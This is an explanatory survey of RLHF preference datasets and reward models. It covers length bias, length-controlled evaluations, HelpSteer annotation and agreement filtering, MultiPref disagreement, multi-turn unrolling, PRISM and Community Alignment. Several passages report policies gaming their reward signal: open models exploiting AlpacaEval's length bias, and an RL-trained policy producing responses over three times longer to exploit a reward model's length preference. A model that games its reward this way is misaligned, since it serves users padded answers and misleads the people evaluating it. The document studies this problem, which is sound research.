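On WebGPT, balancing removed the length bias, but the new reward model's accuracy fell almost to chance, below that of always picking the longer answer. Balancing has to discard at least 11% of the WebGPT pairs, because the longer answer is preferred in 55.7% of them and the shorter in 44.3%. Losing about that much data would hardly explain the drop, so the original reward model had probably learned little from this data apart from length.

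StackExchange gave the best result. The balanced reward model's accuracy fell, but some fall is expected because the test pairs still favour longer answers and the model no longer does. The policy trained with it wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, down from 203 before PPO, yet the simulated judges preferred them to the ordinary PPO policy's answers 57% of the time. A reward model can therefore learn useful things from votes on technical answers without relying on length.

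On RLCD, the correlation barely changed. The new policy's answers were shorter than the ordinary PPO policy's (82 tokens compared with 94), and the judges preferred them only 44% of the time. Balancing removes the link between length and the label, but length can still be correlated with other features of an answer. For example, a reward model that has learned to score detailed explanations highly will still tend to give longer answers higher scores. This may explain the RLCD result, though the experiment does not identify the features involved.

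The researchers also added artificial pairs in which even the rejected answer to a question was labeled better than an answer to a different question, to train the reward model to check whether an answer fits its prompt. Correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.43, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. On StackExchange, the resulting policy beat the ordinary one 58% of the time with answers of about the same length, but on RLCD it won only 44% of the time.

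Later corrections for length caused other problems. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bias After Another* that several newer reward models penalise verbose answers even when they are correct. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Bias Substitution* that a length penalty made a policy overconfident and less accurate.

### Easy pairs that follow the length rule

To learn why reward models rely so heavily on length, Singhal and colleagues trained them for five passes over the data and tracked each pair's scores. For every pair, they averaged the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score over all passes except the first. A large positive average means that the model's scores strongly matched the label, and a large negative one means that they strongly contradicted it.

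Most pairs had averages near zero, so the models had learned little from them. The researchers grouped the pairs by this average and found that length-rule accuracy rose steadily with it. The chosen response was usually the longer one in pairs that a model got confidently right, and the shorter one in pairs it got confidently wrong. They concluded that a small set of easy pairs, in which the longer response wins, may have a disproportionate influence on training.

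This pattern alone does not prove that the easy pairs caused the bias, because any reward model that scores by length will be confident when the length gap is wide, right when the longer response won and wrong when it lost. The researchers tested the idea more directly by training only on the low-confidence pairs, about half of the data. On StackExchange the correlation fell from 0.55 to 0.31, but on WebGPT it fell only from 0.72 to 0.67, and accuracy dropped on all three datasets. Removing the easy pairs therefore did not eliminate the bias. Based on the derivation above, the reason may be that if most labels are hard to predict from content, even a weak length rule is among the easiest things left to learn.

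A reward model with 13 billion parameters was only slightly more accurate than the original with 7 billion, so model size was not the main obstacle either.

### The case for longer answers

Length may also be a fair sign of quality. A longer answer can include an explanation, an example or a warning that a shorter one leaves out. If people prefer the longer answer for that reason, a reward model should score it higher.

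People often prefer longer answers, but not in every dataset. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) examined 14 widely used preference datasets and found that chosen responses were generally longer than rejected ones. *PARIKSHA* (2024) compared human and model judges on multilingual data and found that both slightly preferred the longer response. This preference grew with the difference in length but weakened when the difference exceeded 100 words. In *Peering Through Preferences*, by contrast, preferred and rejected responses had the same average length.

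Hu and colleagues argue that longer answers win because of the extra information they contain, not the length itself. They divide the quality of an answer into "desirability", which includes correctness and consistency, and "information mass", which they estimate with a measure of entropy. To test this, they prompted GPT-4 to answer the same questions in different ways and asked another copy of GPT-4 to compare the results with ordinary answers. Detailed answers beat the ordinary ones, which beat concise answers. But longer answers lost when they only repeated the ordinary answer three times or were padded with broad, unrelated details.

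Very long answers were less successful too. Hu and colleagues asked for answers in five ranges of length and compared each set with the ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words:

| Average length (words) | Win rate against ordinary answers |
|---|---|
| 146 | 20.7% |
| 355 | 47.3% |
| 541 | 62.6% |
| 708 | 71.2% |
| 913 | 67.0% |

These experiments are good evidence that judges do more than count words, but weaker evidence that the added information is worth having. The entropy measure does not capture whether a statement is true, and a request for detail may improve an answer in other ways. In *AlpacaFarm*, 40 steps of PPO on human preferences increased the average answer from 278 to 683 characters. The researchers still saw invented facts and could not tell whether accuracy had improved. One policy trained on simulated preferences answered a question about who made Berlin with a paragraph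 about Celtic founders and Roman conquerors who renamed the city "Berlinium".

Hu and colleagues also gave GPT-4's concise, ordinary and detailed answers to ten public reward models. All ten scored the detailed answers highest and the concise ones lowest. This could be because the models reward information or because they reward length. The StackExchange result is more informative because balancing produced shorter answers that the judges preferred, so at least some of the length that the original reward model had encouraged was unnecessary.

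### Controlling for length in evaluations

Length bias also affects the benchmarks developers use to compare chat models. AlpacaEval, for example, uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that developers could easily manipulate the result. The baseline model won only 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when asked to be concise, but 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

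Their correction predicts each judgement with a logistic regression:

P(model preferred) = σ(model term + φ × tanh(gap / s) + instruction term)

The gap is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of the gaps. The tanh function flattens out, so each further increase in length matters less. The instruction term accounts for some tasks being harder for the baseline than others. After fitting the regression, the researchers set the gap to zero and calculated the win rate the model would have had with answers as long as the baseline's.

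The range for the baseline model narrowed to between 41.9% and 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. One version of GPT-4 climbed 20 places, while several open models trained on preferences fell 8. Dubois and colleagues say this is consistent with open models having exploited the benchmark's length bias.

The corrected score could still be manipulated. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that changing only the requested response length moved one model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29%.

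Hu and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They had 25 people from the technology industry judge GPT-4's answers, and the corrected win rates differed widely from these human preferences. As an alternative, they compared each answer with a reference from the same 200-word range of length:

| Answers by GPT-4 | Human win rate, ordinary reference | Human win rate, reference of similar length | Length-controlled win rate |
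|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 29.6% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% | 54.1% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 58.9% | 49.4% |

The correction estimates what judges would prefer if the answers were equally long, so the second column is not a fair test of it. The third column is a fairer test, and the correction is off by 6, 2 and 10 points there, instead of 24, 7 and 17. It still undervalues the last kind of answer considerably. Comparing answers of similar length avoids the regression's assumptions, but a range of 200 words allows large differences in length, especially among short answers.

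Chatbot Arena's style control applies the same kind of regression to human votes. According to LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), it divides the difference between the two responses' lengths by their sum. Responses of 500 and 520 tokens have a relative gap of 0.02, while responses of 20 and 40 tokens have a gap of 0.33, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens.

Length mattered far more than formatting. Its coefficient was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the features have a standard deviation of 1, a coefficient of 0.249 means an answer one standard deviation longer, from an equally strong model, wins about 56% of the time. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so much of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for longer answers. Controlling for all four features moved Grok-2-mini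 from 6th place to 18th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. The platform later added controls for emojis and emotional tone, which Chen, Chiang and colleagues suspected also influenced votes (*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*).

LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational. A worked explanation of a reasoning problem makes an answer both longer and better, so the regression may attribute part of the improvement to style.

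## 2023 to 2025: trained annotators and several judgements per pair

In most earlier preference datasets, one person judged each pair. If that person preferred the longer answer, the data doesn't show whether a second person would have agreed. Between 2023 and 2025, NVIDIA released the HelpSteer datasets, most of which have three to five judgements per item. MultiPref, another open dataset, has four per pair. NVIDIA filters out most of the disagreement between annotators, whereas MultiPref keeps it.

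### From ratings to preferences

In the first HelpSteer dataset, from 2023, one annotator rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The dataset has no comparisons between responses. The prompts came from business tasks such as summarising a document, so they averaged 2,492 characters, while the responses averaged 497.

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) kept the five ratings but changed most of the rest. Over 95% of its prompts came from ShareGPT, a website where ChatGPT users shared their conversations. To make the annotators' task easier, it used two responses per prompt instead of four, and the two always came from different sources. At least three people rated each response, and two more joined if the helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points. The average was 3.41 annotators, so roughly a fifth of the samples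 must have needed the extra two.

The new responses averaged 1,493 characters, three times as many as before, but the correlation between a response's length and its helpfulness rating fell from 0.20 to 0.08. The correlation between correctness and helpfulness ratings rose from 0.85 to 0.94. These correlations cover responses to different prompts, so they don't show how often annotators preferred the longer of two responses to the same prompt.

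Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, added direct comparisons of the same responses, which the annotators had made alongside their ratings. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, then applied the method to new prompts and recruited specialists. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science questions, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency for prompts in 13 languages other than English. More than 6,400 people took part. (Zhilin Wang is the first author of all three papers.)

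| Dataset | Released | What annotators recorded | Judges per item | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 2023 | Five ratings per response | 1 | About 10,000 prompts, four responses each |
| HelpSteer2 | 2024 | Five ratings per response | 3 to 5 | 10,681 prompts, two responses each |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 2024 | A preference, its strength and a written reason | 3 to 5 | 9,125 pairs |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2025 | A preference, its strength and a written reason | 3 to 5 | 40,476 pairs |

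### How several judgements become one label

The two preference datasets share a procedure:

1. Three to five annotators compare the responses independently. They choose −3, −2 or −1 if the first response is much better, better or slightly better, and 1, 2 or 3 if the second one is.
2. Each annotator writes a short reason for the choice.
3. The researchers keep the three judgements that are closest to each other.
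4. They discard the pair if those three span more than two points.
5. They average the three and round to the nearest whole number.

The scale has no zero because the researchers wanted annotators to look for differences instead of choosing a neutral score. Annotators could still mark both responses as invalid. If they otherwise considered two responses tied, their instructions were to slightly prefer the shorter one.

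In an example from Wang and colleagues, four annotators score a pair −3, −1, 2 and 3. The closest three scores, −1, 2 and 3, span four points, so the researchers discard the pair. They discarded 10% of the pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference for this reason. Scores of −1, −1 and 1 span only two points, so that pair stays, but its average rounds to zero. Of the 9,125 pairs that stayed, 22% had averages that rounded to zero. Reward models train on the other 7,118.

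A pair with five valid judgements always passes the filter, because at least three of the five must fall on the same side of the scale, and any three on the same side span at most two points. If five people give −3, −3, −2, 2 and 3, the rule keeps the first three and the label becomes −3, "much better", although two of the five clearly preferred the other response.

It also follows that the three remaining judges agree on the better response in every pair used for training, even if the original annotators disagreed. Three judgements that span at most two points can favour different responses only if all of them are −1 or 1. Their average then rounds to zero, and the pair is not used.

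### Why an agreement of 0.890 is not comparable

The HelpSteer papers measure agreement with quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Disagreement is the average squared difference between two judges' labels, so a four-point difference counts sixteen times as much as a one-point difference. The chance level is the disagreement expected if the judges assigned the same mix of labels at random. If the average squared difference is 2 for the real labels and would be 8 for random ones, kappa is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

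HelpSteer3-Preference has a kappa of 0.890, which conventionally counts as strong. But Wang and colleagues calculated it after removing outlying judgements and the pairs with wide disagreement. The effect of such filtering is clear from the earlier datasets and from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, who calculated kappa with the disagreements left in:

| Data | Stage | Weighted kappa |
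|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness ratings | First collection | 0.465 |
| | After clearer guidance, quality checks and keeping the closest three | 0.706 |
| | After also removing wide disagreements | 0.791 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | All judgements | 0.489 |
| | After keeping the closest three and removing wide disagreements | 0.843 |
| | After also removing pairs with a label of zero | 0.878 |
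| HelpSteer3-Preference | After keeping the closest three and removing wide disagreements | 0.890 |
| HelpSteer2, preferences inferred from ratings | Disagreements left in | 0.389 |
| MultiPref | Disagreements left in | 0.268 |

0.489 is a much better guide to how often a new annotator would agree with an earlier one. Most of the rise to 0.843 comes from selection, because nobody changed their mind between the two measurements. For HelpSteer2's ratings, some of the improvement was real, since the team clarified its guidelines and removed unreliable annotators, but the vendor and the researchers also excluded about half of all annotations.

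Wang and colleagues compare their 0.890 with 0.878 for HelpSteer2-Preference, but only their own figure includes pairs with a label of zero. With those pairs included, the HelpSteer2-Preference figure is 0.843, which is the like-for-like comparison. These figures can't be compared with the 63% agreement between crowdworkers and researchers on HH-RLHF, which is a plain percentage based on unfiltered judgements.

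### MultiPref and the reasons people disagree

MultiPref has 10,461 pairs of responses to 5,323 prompts. Two crowdworkers and two people with a graduate degree in a relevant field, drawn from a pool of 227 annotators, judged each pair. According to *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), the annotators independently compared the responses on helpfulness, truthfulness, harmlessness and overall quality. They could mark a slight preference, a clear preference or a tie.

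In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) found that about 26% of the judgements were ties after they removed pairs with very long responses. This is a share of individual judgements, so it is not directly comparable to the 22% of HelpSteer2-Preference pairs with a label of zero. Those zeros come from people who had to choose and chose differently.

Zhang and colleagues found that judges preferred different responses in about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting cases where every preference was slight. They then classified samples of these pairs by the likely cause of the disagreement. A pair could have several causes:

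| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Different tastes in length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Different tastes in formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

One MultiPref user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response was 356 words long and the other 53, and sensible people could prefer either. The classification is a matter of judgement, and the three researchers who did it agreed only moderately (unweighted kappa just under 0.6), but it is still good evidence that much of the disagreement is not error.

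This complicates the earlier finding that people tend to prefer longer answers, because that average includes both people who want detail and people who do not. When annotators split this way, HelpSteer's procedure either discards the pair or converts the split into a unanimous vote for one side.

A reward model trained on the resulting labels does not learn which pairs divide people. When Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict HelpSteer2's combined ratings, its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when judges agreed on a preference and 1.22 when they were divided. Across all the ordinary reward models they tested, the score difference was no better than chance at separating divisive pairs from agreed ones. Training on every individual judgement instead of the combined label did not help. They had more success with a model that predicts both an average score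 for each response and how widely people's scores would vary. On MultiPref, it identified divisive pairs moderately well and picked the preferred response about as often as the ordinary models did.

### In-filled conversations

HelpSteer3-Preference and its predecessor include conversations of several exchanges, but the annotators judged only the last response. The user messages came from real users on ShareGPT or WildChat, a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. Licence terms may restrict how others can use ChatGPT's text, so NVIDIA kept it out of the release by replacing the assistant's earlier replies with new ones from other models, a step called in-filling.

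In-filling can make a conversation incoherent. Suppose ChatGPT had told a user that yellow basil leaves come from too much water, and the user answered, "I only water it once a week, so it can't be that." If the in-filled reply gives a lack of light as the cause instead, the user's answer no longer makes sense. Wang and colleagues inspected about a hundred in-filled conversations before annotation began and judged this problem rare. In the guidelines, they instructed annotators to assess how well a response dealt with an odd conversation. They suggest that a few such cases might make models more robust to confused users.

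Both candidate responses follow the same in-filled context, so the context cancels in the loss, as it does with Anthropic's data. But each conversation provides only one pair, at the end. Annotators never chose which reply the conversation continued from, so HelpSteer avoids the steering problem in Anthropic's red-teaming conversations. However, no user was reacting to the recorded replies.

### Size, turns and length

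| Data | Pairs | Turns in context | Characters in context | Characters per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 9,125 | 2.8 | 711 | 1,483 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 | 3.5 | 2,638 | 1,695 |
| General | 18,638 | 3.2 | 2,545 | 1,734 |
| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | 3.6 | 2,588 | 1,700 |
| Code | 8,857 | 3.7 | 3,343 | 2,101 |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 4.0 | 2,110 | 1,157 |

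The last four rows are subsets of HelpSteer3-Preference. At roughly four characters per token, its general responses have about 430 tokens, over five times as many as an average HH-RLHF response. Character counts probably understate the length of the multilingual responses, because nearly a third of that subset is in Chinese and a tenth in Korean, and both languages use far fewer characters than English to say the same thing.

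A turn here could be an exchange or a single message. HelpSteer2 provides a way to check, because about 29% of its prompts have several turns and the average over all prompts is 2.83. The other 71% count as one turn each, so the multi-turn prompts must average 7.3 turns:

(2.83 − 0.71 × 1) / 0.29 = 7.3

The character counts suggest that a turn is probably a single message rather than an exchange. A typical multi-turn prompt would then have about four user messages and three replies, rather than more than seven user messages with a reply after each except the last. The average prompt has 713 characters, so multi-turn prompts cannot average more than about 2,460, even if the single-turn ones were empty. That allows an average of at most 340 characters per message if the 7.3 turns are messages, but only 180 if they are exchanges, which is very little when the final responses average 1,493. This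 assumes that the character count includes the assistant's replies, so the message reading is likely but not certain.

The difference affects any comparison with other datasets. A context of 3.5 messages plus the response being judged makes about 2.3 exchanges. HelpSteer3-Preference would then have about as many exchanges per pair as HH-RLHF, which also averages 2.3. The two datasets differ much more in message length than in number of messages.

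### Two vendors and two patterns of labels

NVIDIA hired the annotators through two companies. Scale AI managed the general, science and code subsets, and Translated managed the multilingual one. Scale AI's annotators mostly chose a clear winner, so their labels peak near −2 and 2. The multilingual labels peak at zero and become less common towards the extremes.

Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, explicitly or not, to give stronger judgements. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts might be easier because ShareGPT users shared them before April 2023, when models were weaker. Neither explanation is enough by itself. Scale AI also supplied the annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference, whose labels have a single peak at zero. The code prompts also came from ShareGPT, and their labels have two peaks. Something else changed between 2024 and 2025, perhaps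 the guidelines, which now tied preference strength to the difference in helpfulness ratings, or the mix of models that wrote the responses.

Given this pattern, a 2 from one group of annotators may reflect the same difference in quality as a 1 from another, so a loss that uses preference strength would treat equal differences unequally. Labels far from zero also raise kappa, even if the judges disagree by the same amount, because they increase the disagreement expected by chance. The multilingual subset has the lowest kappa, 0.857, which may partly reflect its annotators' more cautious labels.

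### Are ratings or preferences better for training?

HelpSteer2 has ratings and preferences for the same responses, so NVIDIA could directly compare a regression reward model, trained to predict a response's rating, with a Bradley-Terry reward model, trained on the preferences. NVIDIA trained both from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response.

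Wang and colleagues tried three losses for the preferences. One was the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and another was Meta's version with a margin. The third, which they call scaled Bradley-Terry, multiplies the ordinary loss by the strength m of the preference:

loss = −m log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected))

If the chosen response scores 0.8 higher than the other, the loss is 0.37 for "slightly better", 0.74 for "better" and 1.11 for "much better". This has the same effect as showing the model a "better" pair twice and a "much better" pair three times. Meta's margin instead requires a larger difference between the scores for stronger preferences.

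| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five ratings | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness alone | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, ordinary | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |

The best version of each approach did about equally well, and training on ratings first and preferences second did better than either. A final step that exaggerated the difference between the two stages raised the score to 94.1. The two kinds of judgement largely overlap, with a correlation of 0.90 between the preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. But preferences also capture information that ratings alone would lose, since annotators consistently preferred one response 45.5% of the time when both had the same helpfulness rating.

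The overlap is much greater than in *Peering Through Preferences*, where ratings and comparisons contradicted each other more than half the time. This is probably because HelpSteer2's annotators rated both responses one after the other and then compared them, so they could keep their answers consistent. In the other study, the annotators who gave ratings saw one response at a time.

Preference strength seems to help more when it reflects several people's judgements. HelpSteer2-Preference averages preference strength over three judges, and scaling the loss by this average added 1.2 points. Kaufmann and colleagues tested other measures of strength on MultiPref by training reward models to give larger score differences to pairs with stronger preferences. When they used one annotator's statement that a preference was slight or clear, the RewardBench 2 score rose by only 0.6 points, which could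 be chance. When they used the agreement among all four annotators, it rose by 3.0 points. The agreement formula counts a clear preference as 1 and a slight one as 0.5, subtracts votes for the other response and divides by four. For example, two clear votes and one slight vote for A against one slight vote for B give (2 + 0.5 − 0.5) / 4 = 0.5.

With this measure, Kaufmann and colleagues needed about 30% fewer pairs to match an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. They still needed more judgements in total, because calculating agreement took four per pair and the ordinary model used only one. Part of the gain may come from the extra labels. The time annotators took was a poor measure of strength, perhaps because they also had to fill in several other fields.

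### What the written reasons add

NVIDIA used the written reasons to train a model to write a comparison of two responses and then name the better one. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while a version trained only to name the better response scored 90.0. Training on the reasons therefore made the model less accurate, though the training set was small and annotators had written the reasons with little guidance.

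The reasons annotators gave are more useful as a record of what they noticed. In HelpSteer3-Preference, these reasons are one or two sentences long, and Wang and colleagues searched them for words related to each quality. About 49% mention correctness, about the same share mention coherence or clarity, and 31% mention length or detail. In the code subset, where the guidelines called for enough comments in the code, 38% mention length or detail. The search doesn't separate praise for brevity from praise for thoroughness, so it shows that annotators thought about length but not whether they preferred shorter or longer responses.

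### Scores in 2025 and the effect of length

By 2025, the best reward models scored above 95% on RewardBench, so Wang and colleagues used two harder tests. RM-Bench pairs a correct response with one that contains a subtle error, and varies the length and formatting of both. JudgeBench pairs correct and incorrect answers to questions on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. Their best Bradley-Terry models scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, up from previous bests of 70.1% and 64.3%. Their generative reward models, which write a critique of a response before scoring it, reached 84.2% and 75.1%, and averaging 32 scores per response raised these results to 85.5% and 78.6%. But the generative models need over 100 times as much computation per score, which makes them much less practical for RLHF.

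The top Bradley-Terry scores on the two tests belong to different reward models:

| Training data | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3-Preference, multilingual subset | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, three English subsets | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, all subsets | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3% | 68.6% |

All four models started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Training on both parts together gave lower scores than training on either part alone, and only slightly higher scores than training on the much smaller HelpSteer2-Preference. Much of the improvement over earlier records therefore came from the starting model or the training method, and the rest depended on which subsets the researchers chose.

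The multilingual model did well on RM-Bench because length influenced it less. RM-Bench calls a pair easy when the correct response is longer or has more formatting, and hard when the incorrect one does. A model that ignored style would do equally well on both. The gap between them follows the difference in length between preferred and rejected responses in the training data quite closely:

| Training subset | Preferred response (characters) | Rejected response (characters) | Preferred is longer by | Accuracy on easy pairs | Accuracy on hard pairs |
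|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual | 1,130 | 1,091 | 3.6% | 86.5% | 80.0% |
| General | 1,803 | 1,659 | 8.7% | 90.4% | 67.5% |
| Science and mathematics | 1,785 | 1,614 | 10.6% | 90.6% | 70.1% |
| Code | 2,285 | 1,914 | 19.4% | 94.0% | 52.2% |

The model trained on code loses 42 points between easy and hard pairs, while the multilingual one loses 6.5. This fits the earlier derivation of length bias from the average length gap, but four subsets are not enough to prove it, since they also differ in language, vendor, guidelines and size. Formatting is a less likely cause than length, because the multilingual model was slightly less affected by formatting than the English one, even though preferred multilingual responses had relatively more extra headings and bold text than preferred responses in the other subsets.

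Preferred responses were longer in every subset, even though the annotators were trained and had instructions to choose the shorter response in a tie.

The researchers then used the reward models to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with reinforcement learning, and tested the results on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena with an AI judge:

| Policy | Arena Hard score | Average response (characters) |
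|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.4 | 3,020 |
| Trained with the multilingual reward model | 69.8 | 2,946 |
| Trained with NVIDIA's 2024 reward model | 80.7 | 3,558 |
| Trained with the English reward model | 87.0 | 10,203 |

The policy trained with the English reward model scored highest and wrote responses more than three times as long. When asked for a folk tune in a simple text notation, it also explained the notation, listed software for playing the tune and gave tips on composing. Wang and colleagues argue that beginners may welcome the extra material and others can skip it. They also say the policy exploited the reward model's preference for length well beyond anything in the training data.

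The comparison is somewhat uneven because the best run with the English reward model lasted 430 steps, compared with about 100 for the others, which gave the policy more time to learn to exploit that preference. Training with the 2024 reward model, which was built on HelpSteer2 data, produced most of the same improvement on Arena Hard with responses only 18% longer than before, so that much of the gain evidently did not require very long answers.

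## 2024 to 2026: what later turns of a conversation add to the training signal

Anthropic's crowdworkers chose between two replies at every exchange. NVIDIA's annotators judged only the last response, after a conversation history in which the assistant's replies had been filled in. A higher turn count therefore means more judgements in Anthropic's data, but only longer contexts in NVIDIA's. The newer datasets PRISM (2024) and Community Alignment (2025) also record a judgement at every exchange, which makes it easier to examine what the later exchanges contribute.

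### Unrolling a conversation

In the invented basil conversation, the user judged two replies at each of four exchanges. Unrolling it gives four preference pairs:

| Pair | Context | Context length (tokens) | Both responses (tokens) | Processed in training (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First message | 20 | 300 | 340 |
| 2 | The above, the reply chosen in pair 1 and the second message | 220 | 140 | 580 |
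| 3 | The above, the reply chosen in pair 2 and the third message | 290 | 200 | 780 |
| 4 | The above, the reply chosen in pair 3 and the fourth message | 370 | 220 | 960 |

The reward model processes each context twice, once for each response in the pair. Training on all four pairs takes 2,660 tokens, although the messages and replies contain only 940.

The four pairs are not independent because the same person judged them all, on one topic, and the first chosen reply appears in every pair, once as a response and three times as context. If the user misunderstood that reply, the mistake could affect every label. In survey statistics, m observations whose errors correlate at ρ give as much information as m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones, so four pairs with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 2.5. An estimate of a reward model's accuracy on unrolled test pairs is therefore less certain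 than one from the same number of independent pairs.

Splitting the pairs at random can also leak test answers into the training data. Suppose each pair has an 80% chance of going into the training set and pair 1 ends up in the test set. There is then a 99% chance that the training set contains at least one of the three later pairs, whose context includes the reply chosen in pair 1. The rejected reply appears nowhere else, so a reward model might score the chosen reply higher because that text was in its training data. Splitting by conversation prevents this, and splitting by user also keeps the same person's tastes from appearing in both sets.

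Researchers also have to decide how much weight to give each pair. If all pairs have equal weight, a conversation with four exchanges has four times the influence of a conversation with one. Dividing each pair's loss by the number of pairs from its conversation corrects this, but then a judgement counts for less because the user kept talking. The better choice depends on whether the policy will mostly answer opening questions or follow-ups.

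Later contexts leave out rejected replies, so the data also has no example of how to help someone who has already followed the gravel advice.

Judging each conversation only once avoids the overlap. For the same number of labels, it also covers four conversations instead of one, and usually more topics and people. This uses annotators' time better when the conversations already exist. When people have to write their messages live, judging each pair of replies adds relatively little work and gives four labels per conversation instead of one.

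### PRISM: several models, then one

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, wanted to connect people's preferences with their backgrounds. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, and 1,396 of them went on to talk to chatbots after a survey about themselves. Most had six conversations: two on anything they liked, two on something that reflected their values and two on something controversial. The dataset has 8,011 conversations with 27,172 judged exchanges. A conversation went as follows:

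1. The participant writes an opening message.
2. Up to four models, drawn from a pool of 21, respond.
3. The participant rates each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The site records a score from 1 to 100 but does not show the number.
4. The model with the highest score continues the conversation. At each later exchange, it generates two responses to the participant's message by random sampling, and the participant rates both.

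Participants had to continue for at least one more exchange, and the researchers asked them to vary the length of their conversations between two and ten exchanges. The average was 3.4.

That average does not describe the preference pairs very well, because an opening exchange with four rated responses gives six pairs, while a later exchange with two gives only one. PRISM has 8,011 opening exchanges and 19,161 later ones, so the later exchanges can supply at most 19,161 pairs. A 2026 study of reward models extracted about 57,900 pairs without ties from the dataset. At least 67% of these must come from opening exchanges, where the context is a single message, although those make up only 29% of all exchanges. For later exchanges to count in proportion to their number, their pairs need more weight.

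The later responses are also more alike. Kirk and colleagues report that two samples from one model are closer in style and content than responses from different models, and that participants score them more similarly. An appendix to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* shows that after the first exchange the average score rises and the gap between the highest and lowest scores narrows.

Part of that fall occurs because four scores usually span a wider range than two. If scores followed a normal distribution and the responses stayed equally varied, going from four responses to two would reduce the expected range by about 45%. The design clearly makes responses more similar, but the plotted range overstates how much. The higher average is unsurprising, since the participant has just picked the best model.

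When two responses are nearly equal, the label is closer to random. The advantage of similar responses is that any feature they share cancels in the loss, including the general style of the model that wrote them. A reward model therefore cannot learn from such pairs that one developer's chatbot is usually better than another's, and has to find some difference in the replies themselves.

### Community Alignment: varied answers from one model

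Random sampling can leave out answers that many people would prefer. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all the sampled replies are secular, annotators can't record a preference for a religious one.

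The researchers tested this with 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and with 21 language models. People within each country differed widely in the values they preferred in answers to everyday requests, whereas the models' English answers leaned almost entirely towards secular values and self-expression. Four answers drawn from one model by ordinary sampling included one with traditional values only 15% of the time, on average across models. Asking for four responses "that represent diverse values" in a single prompt raised the figure to 60%.

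They call the second method negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They tested its effect on training with PRISM's opening prompts. In one test, a GPT-4o judge labelled as preferred whichever response better reflected values of economic and physical security. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model was then trained on these labels with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and compared with its original version. It won 51% and 62% of comparisons when the training responses came from ordinary sampling, and 81% when they came from the new method. Because the same judge labelled the data and evaluated the results, the test shows that the model could learn the judge's criterion but doesn't show whether people liked the answers better.

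In the survey, participants chose among three curated answers and a default answer from Llama. Americans chose the default 61% of the time and Indians 35%, compared with 25% if all four had been equally popular. Many people are therefore satisfied with the usual answer, which limits the argument for more variety. But researchers can identify the people who aren't satisfied only if the dataset includes alternatives.

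Zhang and colleagues used their method to collect Community Alignment, in which 3,603 paid annotators from the same five countries judged two to four exchanges per conversation. The table compares it with PRISM:

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Judged exchanges | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Opening responses | Up to four, from different models | Three varied responses and one default response, all from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct |
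| Later responses | Two samples from the top-rated model | Four varied responses from the same Llama model |
| Judgement | A score for each response | The best of four |
| Author of the opening message | The judge | The judge or the researchers |
| Author of later messages | The judge | The judge |

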